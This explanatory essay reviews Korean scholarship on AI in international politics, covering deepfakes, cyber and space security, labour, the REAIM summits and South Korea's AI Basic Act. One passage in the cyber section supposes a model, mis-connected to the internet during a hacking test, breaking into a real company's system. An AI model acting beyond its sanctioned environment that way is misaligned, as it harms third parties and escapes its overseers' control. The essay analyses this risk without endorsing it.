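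A deepfake picture of one person harms that person, and a court or a website can deal with it. The problem changes when deepfakes become so common that people stop trusting genuine recordings. Kim and Park reported in 2024 that detection tools were less than 70 per cent accurate. They also cited an estimate that bots (automated accounts and programs) generated about 47 per cent of online traffic in 2022. The second figure is weaker evidence because many bots do routine work, such as indexing pages for search engines.

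Forgeries then become linked to politics. Kim and Park give two examples of the threat to public trust and democracy. The first is the fake pictures of police arresting Donald Trump that spread in March 2023, when he was a former president running in the next election. The second is a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The video can also illustrate the last step, conflict between states, because Ukraine was at war with Russia. Kim counts deepfakes as cyber warfare in a broad sense because they exploit weaknesses in human perception.

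The example fits the three categories better than it fits the sequence. The Zelensky video appeared during a war, so it did not have to grow from a private harm into an international one. In *Study on Emerging Security Threats and National Response*, Bae and Jeong (2023) expect a more abrupt path between countries already in geopolitical conflict. Kim similarly said in his keynote that war and great-power rivalry can feed back into smaller risks, and that links between problems lower the threshold at which a crisis begins.

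These additions make the theory more realistic but harder to test. If a risk can skip steps and the thresholds move, almost any crisis will fit the theory afterwards. Neither Kim's keynote nor Bae and Jeong's article offers a way to measure in advance how close a risk is to a threshold. The framework is more useful to officials as a list of questions, such as which other systems would fail if this one did.

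Kim also saw a danger in calling too many things security problems. He drew on the Copenhagen School, a group of European scholars who argue that an issue becomes a security matter partly because people describe it as one. Such descriptions of emerging threats are hard to check because the threats often lie in the future. He warned of "hyper-securitisation" and gave rumours about COVID-19 and radiation as examples. Deepfakes carry the same danger, because a government that treats every forgery as an attack on the nation gains an excuse to control ordinary speech.

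He proposes matching the form of government action to each threat and building resilience, since no country will have the right system ready for every crisis. Bae and Jeong propose a national warning system that would use AI to combine data on security, disasters and terrorism.

### AI as a tool, a target and an agent

Lee Jong-jin's chapter on cyber security in the 2025 volume has the terms "tools, objects, and agency" in its title.

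The first use is the best documented. CSIS cites a Google report that more than 57 state-backed hacking groups were using AI, including groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Defenders also use AI to analyse information about threats and detect unusual activity.

AI systems are also targets for attackers, who can try to extract a model's training data, corrupt that data or alter an input so that the model misjudges it. Secrets can also leak without an attacker. Kim and Park describe a leak at Samsung Electronics, where engineers in the semiconductor division gave ChatGPT sensitive company information while checking code and preparing meeting minutes, within 20 days of being allowed to use it.

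The agency of AI is more contested. Lee Jong-jin calls it "limited" in the heading of the conclusion, but the publisher predicts in its description of the volume that it will grow. The publisher suggests that future systems could find their own best route through a complex network, keep up a long campaign without human intervention and cooperate with other AI systems. In 2023, Kim had already imagined autonomous attack and defence programs fighting each other with no people present.

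Kim attributes agency even to computer viruses, because they shape events although they are not human. By that standard, AI plainly has agency. Lee Jong-jin's qualification makes more sense if agency means something stronger, the ability to choose and pursue goals.

The difference matters when a model has a task but misjudges its surroundings. Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills in what is meant to be a simulation, but the model is connected to the internet by mistake. The model might break into another company's real system while trying to complete the exercise.

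Such a case would be compatible with limited agency in the stronger sense, since the model would be carrying out a task people had set, not pursuing a purpose of its own. The break-in would still do real damage, so limited agency is little reassurance about a model as good at exploiting software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

In space, AI helps operators identify and track satellites, debris and objects on the ground, at sea and in the air, while satellites supply data that improve AI. According to the publisher's text, attackers could exploit flaws in the algorithms or in how they learn, and the harm could be especially great if armed forces relied on the results to make decisions. Kim's 2023 article raises the possibility that somebody could hack the AI on a satellite and change the satellite's path so that it collides with another. Interference with GPS was already a problem when he wrote.

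### Work

The available information on these books covers work much less than war. The 2018 volume's position on labour is unknown. According to the publisher's text for the 2025 volume, AI will change the labour market, education, social relations and even the idea of what a human being is. The text calls for public debate and for ethical and legal frameworks at an early stage, so that people and AI can coexist. It does not identify the occupations at risk or propose a particular law.

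Lawmakers have reason to act early because workers and schools need years to adjust, while companies can adopt new software in months. But lawmakers would have to act before they knew which jobs AI would change. Even a fall in hiring would not prove that AI was the cause, because a weak economy or an earlier hiring boom could have the same effect. To find out, a researcher would have to compare similar workers with different exposure to AI, before and after employers adopted it, and rule out other changes that affected only one group.

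Sung, Kim and Hwang explain in *The Impact of Automation on Combat Effectiveness* that demographic change is sharply reducing the number of personnel available to South Korea's armed forces, which has made unmanned combat systems a critical priority. A machine that fills a post the army cannot recruit for does not put a soldier out of work, but the same machine could displace someone in a civilian industry with plenty of applicants. The effect of AI on employment therefore depends partly on how scarce workers already are.

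## Why international rules for AI lag behind

A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others, but most of the laws it must obey stop at a border. The governance gap is the distance between what AI does across borders and the rules that bind those who build and use it. The chapter headings and publisher's description of *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of International Politics* point to four causes:

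- AI changes faster than governments can agree on rules for it.
- Great powers use rules to restrain each other.
- Governments put national security ahead of the norms they share.
- Many states know too little about AI to take a real part in negotiations.

It is unknown whether the 2018 volume already named any of these causes. They call for different remedies. Faster procedures would help if speed were the main problem, but they would not help with a government that does not want to be bound by rules.

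### Speed, security and knowledge

The publisher writes that AI may develop faster than people can imagine. Lawmakers are struggling to keep to their own timetables. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a South Korean lawyer, notes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* ("Our Company Should Draw an 'AI Map'") that the European Union has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027. But the EU chose to delay rules it had already written, so the speed of AI development only partly explains the lag.

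Song Tae-eun's chapter covers AI security and AI safety separately, then discusses the tensions between AI norms, multilateral diplomacy and national security. Security usually means protection against hostile people or states, while safety means preventing harm from the AI system itself. Rivals can both gain from safer systems, but each may see the other's security as a threat. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act already give security priority by exempting AI made only for defence or national security.

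The chapter concludes with multilateral diplomacy that includes "civilian participation". The Korean word is probably 민간 (*mingan*), which covers companies as well as charities and campaign groups. There is a practical reason to include companies, since they build the models and often learn of their faults before governments do. But companies also have an interest in weak rules, which is a reason to include independent researchers and campaigners.

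On knowledge, the publisher argues that friendly major powers should help developing countries build their AI capabilities, so that these countries can contribute to discussions of norms. The major powers may expect something in return. In his 2024 lecture, Kim described coalition-building with developing countries as partly a way of "gathering one's own side" (내편 모으기). A government that trains another country's officials may also win their support for its preferred rules.

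### Three approaches to regulation

The publisher's account of AI regulation, which appears to summarise Lee Soo-yeon's chapter, compares three approaches. The United States relies on its technological strength. China uses authoritarian control at home and tries to act as a counterweight abroad. The European Union relies on normative power, the ability to persuade others that its standards are right, and tries not to side with either rival.

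According to the publisher, all three aim largely to hold back an opponent, and whoever dominates AI governance will find it easier to dominate the technology. The first claim fits American chip controls well but is less convincing for the EU, whose AI Act applies to European companies too.

Kim described a similar three-way contest in his lecture, with the United States, China and the EU putting forward different ideas of what needs protection, including social safety, economic security, regime stability and human security. He argued that conflicting interests underlie this competition over norms. If so, better drafting will not produce agreement, because the parties disagree about what the rules are for.

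European influence is hard to measure. Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyuk-woo (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화* ("Enforcement of the EU AI Act Begins in Earnest") that the EU's transparency duties and its powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. People in South Korean industry expected little extra effect at home because the country's own AI law was already in force. South Korea may have followed the European example, but countries with similar problems can pass similar laws independently.

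The publisher also says the common expectation in the book is that future American strategy will favor deregulation, and warns that an "America First" AI policy could weaken Western cooperation on norms.

### Limits on possession and limits on use

The publisher's claim that military AI is "impossible to regulate, unlike nuclear weapons" depends on how the technology spreads. Nuclear weapons need materials that few states can make, whereas AI is commercially valuable, useful for almost anything and easy to adapt for armed forces, so no agreement could confine it to a few countries. The publisher adds that an arms race has already begun, and that innovation will do more than moral appeals to secure an advantage.

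In the passage on norms, the publisher argues instead that the race could get out of control whatever each government intends, so even rivals have a common interest in managing it. This argument also depends on states following rules that their rivals might break, and the publisher does not explain why states would do so.

The two passages are consistent if the first is about possession and the second is about use. The spread of AI shows that governments cannot stop each other from having it, but they could still agree on how to use it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is a precedent, since it banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let states keep stocks of them. Some states broke the ban, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

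Military use of AI is harder to verify than use of poison gas, because doctors can identify gas injuries but autonomy leaves little trace. A limit on use would therefore work best where governments have their own reasons to comply. For example, few leaders would want software to start a nuclear war without their approval.

### The test of the military AI summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which South Korea and the Netherlands started, are a good test of this idea because their documents are about how armed forces develop and use AI. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares the three summits held so far.

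| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The last figure comes from the list of endorsing countries, including South Korea, in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Only 35 of the 85 countries present had signed when the summit closed in February, and RSIS counted 40 later that month. Late endorsements have reduced the fall in signatories since the Seoul summit but not reversed it.

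The Seoul summit attracted more states than the one in The Hague even though China withheld its support, so other countries can go ahead without one of the great powers. Two years later, delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign the declaration. Kim's publisher had warned of roughly this four months earlier.

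The United States and China can also criticise each other for refusing to accept international rules. In an article summarised in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a Beijing Daily reporter attributed Washington's refusal to accept binding rules on military AI to strategic calculation. Neither country signed the declaration, which was not binding.

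In September 2025, an expert commission set up through the summits made five main recommendations. According to RSIS, the A Coruña document took up two of them, one on ethical principles and international law and the other on human responsibility throughout a system's life. It left out the other three, which called for a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network of experts to help states build their knowledge, and a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

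The omission of nuclear control counts against the publisher's explanation. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the problem of AI spreading to everyone hardly arises. The proposed rule would also let them all keep their arsenals. Yet all nine voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. In RSIS's view, they did not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. The obstacle here is unwillingness to accept limits, which would remain even if AI were scarce.

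Talks on autonomous weapons ran into similar trouble in November 2026. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a large majority.

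Calling international rules for military AI impossible is therefore too strong. More than 60 states accepted general limits on its use in Seoul, and willing states can still adopt stricter ones among themselves. But the summits have not shown that a non-binding document changes how armies act, and the states with the most advanced military AI did not endorse the latest one.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

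Lee Soo-yeon prefers the Hiroshima AI Process as a forum for South Korea. The G7 began the process in 2023 under Japan's presidency, and it produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. South Korea is not in the G7, so she proposes that it take an active role as a partner country and gradually seek a greater say.

This process is an easy way to gain influence, but mainly on the American side. Kim's lecture counted it among diplomatic efforts led by the United States, while China preferred to work through the UN. A country that hopes to broker between Western and non-Western norms cannot do so only in a forum that China does not belong to.

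South Korea's experience with REAIM suggests Lee may be too cautious. The country helped start the process, hosted the best-supported summit and, with the Netherlands, sponsored UN resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. Kim had listed hosting conferences on AI norms as a task for a middle power, along with promoting "AI peace", a vision that goes beyond AI security. Hosting gave Seoul influence over the agenda, though it could not keep China's support. The Hiroshima and REAIM routes are compatible, since the Hiroshima code is for companies and the REAIM documents are for armed forces.

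### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Three months before the AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the publisher complained that South Korea favours regulation over promotion. Lee Kwang-wook explains that the Act is meant both to promote the industry and to regulate part of it. Amendments in force since 21 July added measures to promote AI, including its adoption by public bodies.

The obligations apply to businesses that develop AI and to those that build another company's AI into their own products or services, such as a shop that offers customers a chatbot based on someone else's model. A firm is not covered merely because its staff use AI to summarise internal documents.

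Before offering a product, a business must check whether the product counts as "high-impact" AI, which could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. Typical areas include medical care, hiring and loan decisions. A business that is unsure can ask the science ministry. Providers of high-impact or generative AI must tell users in advance that a service runs on AI. They must also label what generative AI produces, with clearer notices for sounds, images and videos that people could mistake for real ones.

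So far the government has applied the law gently. Shim Jae-min (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* ("AWS: South Korea's AI Basic Act a Reference Case for Global Regulation"), reports that it put guidance and adjustment ahead of punishment in the first year. Amazon's cloud business praised this approach, though as a large technology company it has an interest in light enforcement. The record AI budget for 2027 also makes it hard to say that the state neglects promoting AI.

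Businesses complain with more reason about uncertainty. By September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, according to Cho Byeo-ri (2026) in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* ("Gaps in Interpretation Across the AI Basic Act"). About seven in ten concerned transparency (212) or high-impact AI (117). A company may use an invisible watermark, for instance, but must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. A parliamentary committee is considering an amendment that would divide labelling duties between the developers of models and the businesses that use them.

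Vague wording can hurt the public as well. In Kim Dong-won's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) ("How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?"), the lawyer Kang Ji-won gives the example of a bank that screens loan applicants with its own AI. The bank could argue that the Act's duties do not apply to it because it provides loans, not AI. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them, and would have no reason to challenge the result. Kang thinks lawmakers should rule out this reading of the Act, but does not claim that the bank would be exempt.

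The law is also struggling with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service told the same seminar that an agent can take many steps in a short time, so investigators may not be able to tell which one went wrong. Checking only at the end may be too late, but requiring a person to approve every step would remove much of the benefit. Jung wants records that let investigators reconstruct an accident, and clearer rules on compensation and on how developers and operators share responsibility. He also wants the costs assessed before parliament adds more regulation. The speed of the technology causes these problems even in a single country with a working legislature.
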